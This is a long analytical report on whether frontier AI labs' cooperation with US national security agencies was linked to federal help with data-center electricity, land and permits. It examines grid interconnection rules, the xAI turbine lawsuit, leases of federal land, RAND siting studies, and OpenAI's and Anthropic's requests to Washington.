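# Federal help with power, land and permits, and its part in AI labs' cooperation on national security

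## What is the claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the state of the art. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Starting in 2024, frontier labs asked the federal government to help them get electricity, land and permits for data centers, the buildings that house the specialized chips their models run on.

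In roughly the same years, the labs moved closer to the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, and several that had avoided military work took it up between 2023 and 2025. Google, for instance, had pledged in 2018 not to use AI for weapons, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that it quietly dropped the pledge. In late 2025, *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025) still described strong partnerships between AI firms and security agencies as "few and far between". Buchanan and Collins had both worked on technology policy in the Biden White House.

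The claim is that AI labs cooperated on national security partly because they wanted federal help with power, land and permits, or had already received it. Lab–state alignment is a convenient name for this cooperation. It is unrelated to "alignment" in the usual AI sense, which means making a model's behavior match human values.

### Why the labs need gigawatts, and need them soon

Training a model means running calculations over a very large body of text until the model learns the patterns in it. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts a recent frontier training run at around 10^26 calculations. To finish in a reasonable time, a lab runs hundreds of thousands of chips at once. The chips draw less than half of the data center's power, and cooling takes much of the rest. Labs also use many times as much computing for experiments and abandoned models as for the final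 run.

AI labs also need power for inference, the work of answering users. A short question to a free chatbot takes about 0.6 watt-hours, less than a microwave uses in ten seconds. But ChatGPT alone had roughly a billion weekly users by June 2026, and AI agents that work through long tasks use far more energy per request.

Training and inference need different buildings. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) explains that inference can run in many smaller data centers near customers, while the largest training runs have mostly needed one huge cluster of linked chips. Labs look for sites that draw as much power as a city because of training. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts (MW) on average, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic–Amazon campus at New Carlisle as the biggest operating site, with about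 1,037 MW of computing capacity in November 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

In 2025, Anthropic forecast that it would need a 5 GW data center for a single training run in 2028, and that the American AI sector would need at least 50 GW by that year. The 5 GW figure now looks high. The largest planned site on Epoch AI's list should reach about 2.3 GW of computing capacity in 2028, and Anthropic published its forecast in a document asking for federal action, so it had no reason to guess low. Still, the power needed for training is rising steeply. Epoch AI, working with the electricity research institute EPRI, forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW.

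AI labs are short of time more than money. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, calculated that a year's electricity for an AI chip costs about 5 percent as much as a year's share of the hardware, so a company will pay a great deal to get power early. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a 100 MW American data center worth some $10 billion over its life. A one-year delay costs it about $543 million, while doubling its electricity price costs $441 million. Delay postpones income of nearly $200 million a month at full capacity and leaves money already committed idle, sometimes while interest accrues. A lab that gets its chips running sooner also has more computing power for its next model, which brings in customers and speeds up later research. The financial model rests on public data and contestable assumptions, as the paper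 acknowledges, and 100 MW is now small for a frontier site.

Much of the delay comes at interconnection, the approval and equipment needed to connect a power plant or a large electricity consumer to the grid. The median wait for power plants has grown from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months, according to the magazine Works in Progress. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that a government that can actually shorten approval times has wide freedom to shape its bargains with developers.

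It is less clear how much labs need federal help. IFP reported in 2025 that the largest maker of gas turbines had sold out beyond 2030, which would leave labs with few alternatives to grid power. Ostrovsky thinks American power supply will "probably" keep up, because firms that can afford the chips can afford the power, and points out that xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data center online in 122 days. The largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If the optimists are right, federal help saves a lab some months. Those months are worth a lot, but a lab that can pay to save the same time another way could still refuse the government's national security requests.

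### Four accounts of the connection

In an explicit exchange, government help is conditional on national security cooperation, and both sides know it. People close to policy have openly proposed such deals. IFP proposed that the government help finance power plants and speed up permits in "Special Compute Zones" and, in return, require the labs to protect their models from theft. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on overseeing the models that labs use internally, lists energy, land-use rights and faster permits among the things a government could offer in exchange for cooperation on safety and security. Buchanan and Collins come closest to a military bargain, in which the state helps with energy, talent and protection from spies, and the labs help the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI.

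These proposals show that the idea was respectable. They are also weak evidence against the deal having existed already, since two recent White House officials probably would not have urged a bargain they knew was in force. But their inside knowledge covers the Biden years better than the Trump years, and Buchanan advises AI companies, including Anthropic, that stood to gain from federal help. IFP also wanted something different from labs in return, which was better security. A lab can guard its models against Chinese spies without working for the military, so a security clause in a lease would not by itself show that the tenant had traded defense work for land.

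Anticipatory cooperation doesn't require the government to demand anything. A lab offers to cooperate because it hopes for federal help later or fears losing help it already has. The government may never have thought of linking help to cooperation.

Suppose a company, Halden, wants to lease a disused airfield from a federal land agency. In one version, an official says the agency will sign once Halden puts its model on a military network. Halden does so and gets the lease. In the other version, nobody at the agency mentions the military. Halden's chief executive notices that the last two tenants both had defense contracts, offers the model to the military in March, and applies for the airfield in June. Halden again gets the lease. A newspaper would report the same events in the same order both times. In the first version, Halden would have lost the airfield if it had kept its model to itself.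 Nobody, including Halden, knows whether that is also true in the second.

The help and the cooperation may have a common cause, and the obvious candidate is rivalry with China. *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, treats electricity as part of that rivalry. It reports that since 2010 China has added about 50 GW of generating capacity a year on average, and the United States about 1 GW. An official who worries about that gap will want American data centers built faster, and will probably also want the military to have the best American models. Neither wish depends on the other, and the people who run the labs may share both. Another possible common cause is the growth of the models themselves, because bigger models need more power and are also more useful to the military.

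The remaining account reverses cause and effect. In this account, the labs wanted power and permits anyway, for commercial reasons, and framed their requests as matters of national security because that argument works in Washington. Abiri collects examples from the submissions that companies made in March 2025 for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Anthropic warned that a failure to meet AI's energy needs might force American developers to move overseas. The most telling examples are from OpenAI and Google, which used the same security argument to ask for relief from state AI laws, a request unrelated to electricity. When companies use one argument for whatever they request, it starts to look like a sales pitch. But companies can sincerely believe their own pitch, and a public submission cannot settle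 whether the fear of China or the wish for permits came first.

More than one explanation may be true. Fear of China could explain why officials wanted both to help the labs and to have their cooperation on national security, while a particular lab cooperated mainly to stay in favor. The explanation may also differ between labs, such as xAI and Google.

### What each account predicts

| Account | Documents | Timing | Differences between labs | A lab that refuses |
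|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit exchange | A lease, loan, permit or message that makes help depend on security work | Terms come first, then cooperation and help close together, lab by lab | Labs that got help cooperate; labs that got none are under no such pressure | Loses power, land or permits, and officials give the refusal as the reason |
| Anticipatory cooperation | No demand from officials; perhaps internal lab messages about staying in favor | Cooperation comes before help, often just after the government's hold over the labs grows | The labs most exposed to federal decisions move first and furthest | May lose nothing; if it does suffer, other labs hurry to cooperate |
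| Common cause | Both sides cite China or new capabilities, each for its own purposes | Help and cooperation follow the same outside event, in either order | Labs move together, whether or not they need federal help | Keeps its help with building; may lose defense contracts |
| Reverse direction | Security language in requests for power and in requests for unrelated favors | The language grows as power runs short; defense work comes later or never | The largest requests carry the strongest language, whatever the lab does for the military | Keeps its help as long as the argument about China persuades |

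The most informative of these tests is how a lab is treated after it refuses, as long as we consider what the lab loses. All four accounts allow for a military customer dropping a supplier over contract terms, since customers ordinarily do that. Losing power, land or permits would link the lab's refusal to the federal help.

Comparing labs provides limited evidence because there are only about five of them, and the ones that most need federal help may also be the ones that most need revenue. A young company short of cash has reason to want the Pentagon as a customer whether or not it needs help with power, land or permits.

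Documents that mention both federal help and national security work can also mislead. Mother Jones' *Trump's Push to Build Data Centers for the US Military* (2026) describes a court filing in support of xAI in a permit dispute. Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer of the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), wrote that the continued operation of xAI's model Grok was "a matter of paramount national security". He added that the military had used Grok in striking 2,000 targets within 96 hours. xAI was therefore already working for the military when the military helped it with a permit problem.

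That is consistent with an exchange. It is also consistent with xAI having cooperated in the hope of such a favor, with the Pentagon having come to depend on Grok and not wanting it switched off, or with xAI having learned to present a permit dispute as a question of national defense. Distinguishing between these explanations would require evidence of an earlier promise, or a second lab with the same permit trouble and no military customers.

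### Why coincidence and silence prove little

A piece of evidence E changes the odds between two accounts, A and B, only so far as one of them makes it likelier than the other does:

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}$$

Federal support for data centers and the labs' defense work grew over the same years. We would expect this under all four accounts, so the last fraction is close to one and the odds barely change. More examples of the two growing together do not help if each example is equally likely under every account.

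A signed agreement making a lease conditional on military work would be strong evidence of an exchange. Researchers who trace causes through documents call this a smoking gun. According to BetterEvaluation, a reference site on evaluation methods, finding one strongly supports an explanation, while failing to find one weakens the explanation without eliminating it. How much it weakens depends on how likely the document was to exist and to surface. If, purely for illustration, an explicit exchange leaves a findable record 60% of the time and a common cause never does, a thorough search that finds nothing multiplies the odds of an exchange, relative to a common cause, by 0.4. If anticipatory cooperation leaves a record 5% of the time, the same search multiplies its odds relative to a common cause by 0.95.

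Those two numbers differ because of how the arrangements work. An agency that wants a condition to bind a tenant or a borrower has to put it in writing, usually in a solicitation, a lease or a loan agreement. A tacit understanding can go unwritten, since the official makes no demand and the company has no promise to record. Both have good reason to keep the connection out of their email, and some of what passes between a lab and an intelligence agency is classified anyway. Justice Anthony Kennedy faced the same problem in a 1992 extortion case. He reasoned that a court could infer a bargain from what the official and the payer said and did, because if they had to state it expressly, winks and nods would defeat the law.

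The same reasoning makes anticipatory cooperation too easy to believe, because it is consistent with a friendly record, an empty one, and a government that never made a threat. Only predictions that could prove false can support it. The riskiest is that the labs that depended most on federal decisions should have turned to defense work before those that could build without them.

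## How much of a data center's power, land and permitting does Washington control?

A frontier lab depends on Washington for only some of the decisions that let a data center open, because cities, states and utilities make many of them. Suppose Halden, the invented company that wanted an airfield, instead buys farmland and plans a 1 GW campus there.

| Step | Who decides | Washington's part |
|---|---|---|
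| Zoning and building permits | City or county | None |
| Who may sell the campus electricity, and on what terms | State utility commission | None |
| Connection to the high-voltage grid | Utility or regional grid operator | Partly federal: the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission service in most of the country |
| Air permit for turbines and backup generators | State or local air agency | State or local decision under federal law |
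| Permit to fill wetlands | Army Corps of Engineers | Federal |
| New interstate power line | Each state on the route, and federal agencies where it crosses federal land | Mixed |
| New interstate gas pipeline | FERC | Federal |
| Nuclear reactor | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Federal |

### A campus on private land

Halden goes first to the county, which decides whether farmland may become an industrial site. If the county refuses, no federal agency can overrule it. AI Now Institute's *Siting*, a guide to restricting data centers, recommends zoning and municipal codes because local governments can use them to dictate where and how companies build. Refusal is a real risk. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, talked with more than 150 officials, developers, utilities and others from February to June 2026. Its *Key Considerations for Data Center Development* (2026) warns that future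 projects could lose public consent if developers don't address local concerns.

States regulate retail sales of electricity. This limited President Trump in early 2026, when he wanted to keep data centers from raising household bills. Seven companies, including Google, Meta, xAI and OpenAI, signed his Ratepayer Protection Pledge and promised to build, bring or buy their own generation. But the pledge was voluntary, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Top tech companies sign Trump’s pledge to provide their own power*, and the companies still have to negotiate their rates with utilities and state governments.

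Halden can often avoid the steps that are wholly federal. It needs a wetlands permit only if it fills wetlands or streams that federal law protects, so it can look for a drier site. FERC reviews interstate gas pipelines, but a pipeline that stays inside one state usually needs that state's approval instead. Only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can license a reactor, so it can veto any nuclear plant, but a lab that wants a campus running by 2028 probably won't be waiting for a new reactor.

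A long power line is harder to avoid if the nearest spare electricity is several states away, and authority over such a line is split between jurisdictions. Kalra and colleagues describe TransWest Express, a 732-mile line meant to carry 3 GW of wind power from Wyoming to the Southwest. It took more than 15 years to go from proposal to groundbreaking because of permits, environmental reviews and coordination between jurisdictions. A federal agency can speed up only its own review of such a line. Most developers therefore look for a site where high-capacity lines already exist.

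The federal government has real power over the two remaining steps, connecting to the grid and getting permission to burn gas, and a large campus usually has to take at least one of them.

### Connecting to the grid

Halden asks its utility for 1 GW. Engineers at the utility, or at the regional grid operator that runs the high-voltage lines, then simulate the grid with the new campus on it. They look for lines and transformers that would overload on a hot afternoon or when another line fails, then list the upgrades the grid would need and estimate their cost. Halden signs an agreement and puts up money, and crews build the upgrades. The campus may not be able to draw full power until they finish.

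FERC regulates interstate transmission and its rates, but historically it had not regulated how customers connect. In October 2025 the Energy Department tried to change that by using its power to propose rules to FERC, an independent commission. It argued that FERC had jurisdiction over large customers that connect directly to interstate transmission, and suggested a threshold of 20 MW. POWER's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* (2026) reported that the commission promised in April 2026 to act by the end of June.

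FERC acted on June 18, but it didn't take the jurisdiction it had been offered. It told the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify their rules for large customers or propose better ones. According to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, the orders cover customers of 50 MW or more, and FERC found that a connection study should take no more than 60 to 90 days. FERC also wanted operators to offer interim service, which would let a data center connect before the upgrades are finished if it agrees to cut its use when the grid is strained.

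FERC claimed authority over transmission service and the studies behind it. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026), it left the states authority over the terms of retail sales, who may make those sales, and the siting and construction of the project itself. This fell short of what the administration had wanted, as Sorg and Paullin (2026) noted in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*. Analysts told Bloomberg Law in *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026) that the narrower approach shielded FERC, for now, from lawsuits over the reach of its authority.

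The orders did not change any operator's rules by themselves, and progress was slow over the next few months. PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states, expects to host as much as 70 percent of future American data centers. On October 9, FERC rejected most of a PJM plan for connecting them. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that the commission objected partly because curtailing data centers that lack matching new generation would intrude on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory.

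PJM tried again on November 16 with a plan to study power plants and large customers together and cut the process from two years to 12 months, according to The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times*. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, had warned in October that a combined process could lengthen the delays. Customers could connect sooner under interim service, but they would have to be able to cut their power use within five minutes of an instruction. One failure would suspend the service for 120 days, and a second would end it.

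By December 1 all six operators had filed proposals, which differ widely, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). In New England, a customer that wants firm service would have to bring new power supply with it. The Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the central United States, would share the cost of upgrades among its customers only up to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less. For Halden's 1 GW, the per-megawatt limit would come to $500 million, so the $25 million cap would apply and Halden would pay the rest. FERC still has to rule on these plans. PJM expects to open its first window for requests under the faster process in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*, so a 12-month study would end in late 2028 at the earliest.

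The June orders also leave out large parts of the country. Much of the Southeast and the West has no regional grid operator, and FERC has only kept open the possibility of acting there. Most of Texas runs on a separate grid, ERCOT, whose rates and connection rules FERC doesn't regulate. OpenAI's first campus under Stargate, its data center venture with SoftBank and Oracle, is on the ERCOT grid in Abilene.

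Grid rules are also a poor way to reward a particular lab, because the Federal Power Act forbids terms that are unduly discriminatory or preferential. FERC can speed up the queue for everyone, but it can't lawfully give one lab an earlier place in exchange for cooperation. If PJM studied OpenAI's request before Anthropic's because OpenAI had a Pentagon contract, Anthropic would have a strong complaint.

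### xAI's turbines

Halden could skip much of the wait by generating its own power, as xAI did in Memphis. It would then need an air permit. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national standards and approves each state's plan for meeting them. A state or local agency usually issues the permits.

xAI ran as many as 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1, its first Memphis data center, and the civil rights organization NAACP said that they had no permits. The company later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, IBTimes UK reported in *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. The local health department issued those permits.

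xAI put the power plant for Colossus 2, its second Memphis data center, about a mile across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, which placed it under a different regulator. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental agency required no permit for the turbines, writing that it understood they would be "mobile" and "temporary" because each would stay on a flatbed trailer. At least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of 495 MW were on the site by April 2026, according to the complaint summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. By July there were 59, Tom's Hardware reported in *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

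The NAACP sued in April 2026 under a part of the Clean Air Act that lets citizens enforce the law. In June the Justice Department sided with xAI in the case, arguing that it alone could end such suits, that Mississippi had decided no permit was required, and that federal agencies, including the Pentagon, relied on AI tools. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, made a similar argument in his court filing.

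The attempt failed on October 19, when Judge Debra Brown found that no "fairly possible" reading of the act would let the government dismiss a citizen's suit on its own. On October 30 she rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss and held that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's plan. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law. In August the company had said it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger, permitted plant, which could take at least a year.

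Even with the state regulator, the Justice Department and the Pentagon on its side, xAI could not end the lawsuit. But it did gain time. It had been installing turbines since August 2025, and at the end of October 2026 the court had still not ruled on the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction. A year of power may be worth more to a company racing to train its next model than a final victory in court.

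A hostile administration could hurt data center operators more than the current friendly one could help them. The EPA can bring an enforcement case against an operator that lacks a permit, regardless of the state's position, and it chooses which operators to pursue. A lab with unpermitted turbines therefore has good reason to stay on friendly terms with Washington, even if federal officials never mention the turbines.

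### The same campus on federal land

If Halden is back on its airfield, the county's zoning no longer stands in the way, because the Constitution gives Congress full authority over federal land, as AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* points out. That can decide whether a project gets built. The first data center that the government approved on federal land is in Boulder City, Nevada, whose local government had already rejected it, according to Heatmap's *How the Trump Administration Turned a Solar Farm Into a Data Center*. The real estate news service CoStar says one aim of the whole leasing policy is to avoid land shortages and slow local approvals.

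In exchange, Halden takes on the federal government as its landlord. An agency typically advertises the land, compares bids, picks a developer and negotiates a long lease. Perkins Coie's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026) notes that some federal leases let the agency inspect the site and make the developer restore the land when the lease ends. Private leases usually impose fewer requirements. The agency also has wide discretion over whether to offer the land at all. The lease is the step in Halden's project where an official can most easily add a condition unrelated to electricity.

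Building on federal land also brings in a review that Halden might have avoided on the farmland. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions before making them. It doesn't cover a company's privately funded projects on private land, so Halden could open the farmland campus without NEPA review unless it needed something like a wetlands permit or a large federal loan. The airfield lease is a federal decision, so NEPA applies.

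If a decision is likely to have significant effects, the agency writes an environmental impact statement, and since 2023 the law has given it two years to finish. If the effects are uncertain, it writes a shorter environmental assessment, with a limit of one year. It can skip both if the action falls under a categorical exclusion, a class of actions that the agency has already determined normally have no significant effect. It still has to check each case for unusual circumstances, such as an endangered species on the site.

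Exclusions are the quickest way for Washington to speed up its own part of a project. *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), an executive order issued in July, told agencies to find existing exclusions that could help data centers and to work on new ones. It also told them to presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost doesn't by itself trigger NEPA. A federal loan for 40 percent of the cost of Halden's campus would fall under this presumption.

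But an executive order can't change the statute. Opponents could argue that a gigawatt campus with its own gas plant isn't the kind of project that "normally" has no significant effect. That case would be harder to win than it was before 2025, when the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies in NEPA cases. Still, a lender may not want to wait to find out whether the challenge succeeds.

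### RAND's study of 31 sites

If Halden gets its lease and its exclusion, it will have land and permission to build, but it may have no electricity. RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* (2026) examined this problem at 31 candidate sites. Twelve were military sites that the Department of War had offered for data center leases, 17 belonged to the Energy Department, and two were private.

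The researchers assessed the 12 military sites with an earlier RAND framework covering energy supply, the surrounding energy system, supporting inputs such as land and water, environmental conditions, and governance. They then built a model that estimates the present-value cost of powering a 1 GW data center at each of the 31 sites under four electricity generation scenarios.

Present value converts costs in different years into today's money. In its standard form, if a site costs $C_t$ in year $t$ and the cost of capital is $r$, then

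$$PV=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\frac{C_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

A $1 billion bill due in 15 years is equivalent to about $481 million today at a 5 percent cost of capital, and about $239 million at 10 percent. A higher cost of capital therefore favors sites where most of the cost is fuel bought later over sites that need an expensive plant or power line at the start. The researchers tested how the rankings changed with the cost of capital, the size of the data center and its cooling needs.

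Nearly every site in both departments lacked enough existing generation to power a gigawatt-scale data center without major new infrastructure. At that scale, the energy infrastructure costs about as much as building the data center. Sites in the Southwest ranked highest in most scenarios, and several in the Northeast consistently ranked near the bottom, but the order changed with scale and financing, and no site came first in every scenario.

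RAND also held a workshop in which 14 participants from government and industry worked through a scenario about a federally approved site where residents objected, opponents sued and the parties disagreed over infrastructure. In the exercise, these disputes could grow into overlapping legal, political and security crises that threatened the project. An exercise with 14 people can't show how likely that is, but the participants did identify a problem that a federal lease leaves unsolved, which is that residents who have lost their zoning vote can still go to court.

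RAND advised ranking sites by energy costs and grid connections before inviting bids, and planning the power and buildings together from the start. It also advised agencies to ask bidders how they would meet the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, and to write guidelines on who carries the risks, who handles security and who cleans up afterwards.

Few private sites have a spare gigawatt either, so the main finding doesn't show that federal land is worse than private land. RAND's earlier *Assessing the Energy Potential of Artificial Intelligence Data Center Sites* (2026) graded 17 Energy Department sites from A to D. It put two in its top tier, nine in the middle and six at the bottom. In the category for grid capacity, reliability and connection times, only Los Alamos scored above a C, while the private Stargate campus got a B.

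The site with the most potential power was Rockport, an aging power plant in Indiana, rather than a laboratory or a base. RAND thought that about 4.2 GW might be available there by 2030 and treated this as the likely ceiling for any single grid-connected site in the country. That is less than Anthropic's 5 GW forecast for 2028. Old power plants are attractive because they already have substations and power lines.

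### Emergency orders and loans

The Energy Department has two tools of its own for getting more electricity. One is Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the energy secretary order a power plant to run during an emergency. In 2025 the department used it to keep the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan open past its planned closing date, and then renewed the order. Such orders can help a region that is short of power, like PJM's, which is short by about 6.8 GW. But the electricity goes to the whole grid, and the order doesn't move any particular lab up the queue.

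Loans are easier to direct. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent the power company Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose output Microsoft had agreed to buy. A cheap loan matters less to a rich company than an early grid connection, and matters most when private lenders won't take a risk or when the money fixes a bottleneck at a particular site. In *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race*, Arciniegas Rueda, Bain and colleagues (2025) thought that Energy Department investment could turn two middling sites, a former uranium plant in Ohio and a power plant in Georgia, into strong ones.

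### Which federal decisions matter most

RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) has the best available estimates of what federal action could achieve. RAND started with 66 barriers to expanding the power supply and kept the 17 that could plausibly be addressed by 2030 with a meaningful federal role. Faster permitting might add 16 to 54 GW, better interconnection 65 to 130 GW, backup and on-site generation 11 to 106 GW, and better use of existing lines up to about 7 GW. These rough ranges cover the whole country and every kind of customer, and many of the gains also depend on states, utilities and grid operators. Still, they suggest that the wait to connect to the grid matters more than environmental permits, although NEPA gets more political attention.

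For a single 1 GW campus, the largest gain probably comes from FERC. If PJM's new process works as planned, it saves up to a year. That year might be worth around $5 billion to the campus, if costs grow in proportion to size from the 100 MW data center that Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled. But every large customer in the region gets the gain, whether or not it works with the military.

For a lab that makes its own power without clear permits, the most dangerous federal decision is an EPA enforcement case. Losing its turbines could delay the lab by a year or more, judging by how long xAI expects to need for a replacement plant. Officials can single out one company for enforcement or for a lease of federal land. A lease could save a project that a county has blocked, but it may do nothing for a lab that already owns good land. Loans, wetlands permits and pipeline approvals probably affect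 schedules by months rather than years, and only for projects that need them. Reactor licenses will matter more in the 2030s.

No federal decision shortens the wait for equipment, and for some large gas turbines that wait is now more than five years.

Federal officials would therefore find it hard to trade the decisions that could save the most time for a favor, and the decisions they could easily trade matter only to some labs. A lab that wants to build on a military base, or that runs turbines on a disputed permit, has a lot to lose from an unfavorable federal decision, while a lab that rents its computing from a cloud company with private land in Texas may need very little from the federal government.

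## What did the labs ask Washington for, and what did they offer?

Between September 2024 and May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote to Washington many times about power, land, permits and money. Their public letters and papers show what each company wanted, what reason it gave and whether it promised anything in return.

### The White House meeting and OpenAI's blueprint

On September 12, 2024, Biden administration officials met executives from AI labs, cloud companies, Nvidia and electric utilities to discuss data centers. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic attended, and Ben Buchanan was there for the White House. A year later, Buchanan proposed a bargain between AI companies and the security agencies.

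The White House (2024) account of the meeting mostly lists things the government would do. Officials would form a task force on data centers, led partly by the National Security Council, and help state and local permit offices. The Energy Department would point developers toward its loans, grants and tax credits, and the Army Corps of Engineers would look for existing nationwide permits that could save developers time. The companies promised far less. They would keep talking with policymakers, and the big cloud companies repeated earlier pledges to buy clean energy and reach net-zero emissions. If the Biden White House wanted something in return for its help, it seems more likely to have been clean power than military work.

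Three weeks later, advocacy groups complained to President Biden that he had consulted technology and energy executives but not a wider range of people. The National Consumer Law Center (2024) posted their letter online.

The official account doesn't record what the companies asked for, but after the meeting OpenAI gave officials a document arguing for 5 GW data centers on economic and national security grounds, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pitched White House on Unprecedented Data Center Buildout* (2024). DatacenterDynamics later published the details in *Here's the 5GW, 30 million sq ft data center pitch doc*. OpenAI estimated that one campus would cost $100 billion, hold two million AI chips and earn $40 billion a year. It also estimated the number of jobs a campus would bring to each of 12 states, including all seven battlegrounds in that autumn's presidential election. Alongside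 the job estimates, OpenAI listed China's new reactors and data centers.

On November 4, 2024, the day before the election, OpenAI asked the Commerce Department for grants, incentives and quicker approvals. Benjamin Schwartz, who ran the company's infrastructure policy, wrote in its *Response to NTIA Request for Comments on Bolstering Data Center Growth* (OpenAI, 2024) that investors had $175 billion waiting for infrastructure projects, and that the money would go to projects backed by China if it didn't go to ones backed by the United States. But he also wanted the government to be careful with export controls, so that American companies wouldn't lose sales of technology that foreign suppliers could provide anyway.

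OpenAI (2024) followed on November 13 with an infrastructure blueprint, which it planned to present in Washington that day, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI’s new policy blueprint for AI imagines a role for government*. It contained five proposals:

- AI economic zones, where states and the federal government would speed up permits for data centers, solar and wind farms, and idle nuclear reactors.
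- A National Transmission Highway Act, with new money and legal authority for power lines, fiber-optic cable and gas pipelines.
- Government backstops for "high-value AI public works". A backstop is a government promise that lowers the risk to private lenders, and OpenAI's example was a commitment to buy energy from a new project.
- A compact among North American countries, and later other allies, to share capital, supply chains and talent.
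- Help from the Navy, which according to OpenAI runs about 100 small reactors on its submarines, with building small civilian reactors.

OpenAI's reason was again that China was building faster. It offered something in return only for the economic zones. States that subsidized a project could demand a share of its computing power for their public universities. Kansas, for example, might open a center for AI in farming. This would be a real concession, since labs are always short of computing power, but the benefit would go to states and their universities. OpenAI also wanted the Navy's expertise but offered the Navy nothing in return.

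### The submissions on the AI Action Plan

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked the public for ideas for its AI Action Plan. Anthropic (2025) replied on March 6, proposing that the country build 50 GW of new power for AI by 2027. It wanted agencies to speed up permits and transmission lines, spend existing federal money on energy projects, and consider putting data centers and power plants on federal property. It also expected a single frontier model to need 5 GW by 2027. Four months later, *Build AI in America* moved the date for both figures to 2028, which suggests that they were rough estimates.

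Anthropic's warning that labs might move overseas was partly about security, since a foreign government that hosted their models could steal them or use the data centers as leverage. Anthropic offered nothing in exchange for the electricity. Elsewhere in the submission, it also asked the government to test powerful models for dangerous capabilities, set up classified channels between labs and intelligence agencies, and tell the Defense Department to buy AI faster. It didn't make any of these requests depend on the electricity.

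OpenAI's submission came a week later, signed by Lehane (2025), the company's vice president of global affairs. On infrastructure, he led with financing, supporting a sovereign wealth fund, tax credits, loans, and government guarantees and promises to buy computing power. He also suggested a national security waiver from environmental review, and priority for turbines and transformers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put orders needed for national defense ahead of others.

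Lehane did propose one explicit trade, but it concerned state regulation, not electricity. The government would get access to what companies know "in exchange for" relief from the 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. Companies that volunteered would work with a federal office to test models for security risks, and Congress would shield them from state rules on frontier models.

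To attract volunteers, Lehane also wanted the government to give them an easier path to federal contracts, including national security projects. Defense work was therefore one of the rewards in this plan, and OpenAI was asking for more of it. This makes it harder to argue that labs accepted military work to get something else in return.

In a separate section of the submission on government use of AI, Lehane asked agencies to pay for custom models trained on classified data, and to pay early enough for companies to order chips and electrical transformers and start building. He also wanted faster security clearances for labs "committed to supporting national security". This condition is ordinary, because a company needs the clearance only if it is going to do classified work.

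The administration published its plan in July. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the steps on permits and noted that many of the recommendations reflected the company's own. The overlap doesn't show that Anthropic had persuaded anyone, since its March submission had already praised Trump for making energy supply a priority from his first day in office.

### Requests for federal land

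In spring 2025 the Energy Department asked companies what they would want from a data center site on its land. OpenAI's head of policy for the United States and Canada answered on May 7 in a letter to Neelesh Nerurkar (Park 2025). Nerurkar had attended the September meeting as a White House energy adviser and by then worked at the department.

OpenAI wanted electric power soon above all, along with at least 300 buildable acres, stable ground, industrial quantities of water and good roads or rail. Park also asked for deadlines on federal reviews, simple leases, electricity rates designed for data centers, tax breaks, low-interest loans and "purchase guarantees to anchor revenue streams". Under such a guarantee, the government would promise to buy some of a data center's computing power, which would reassure the banks lending money to build it.

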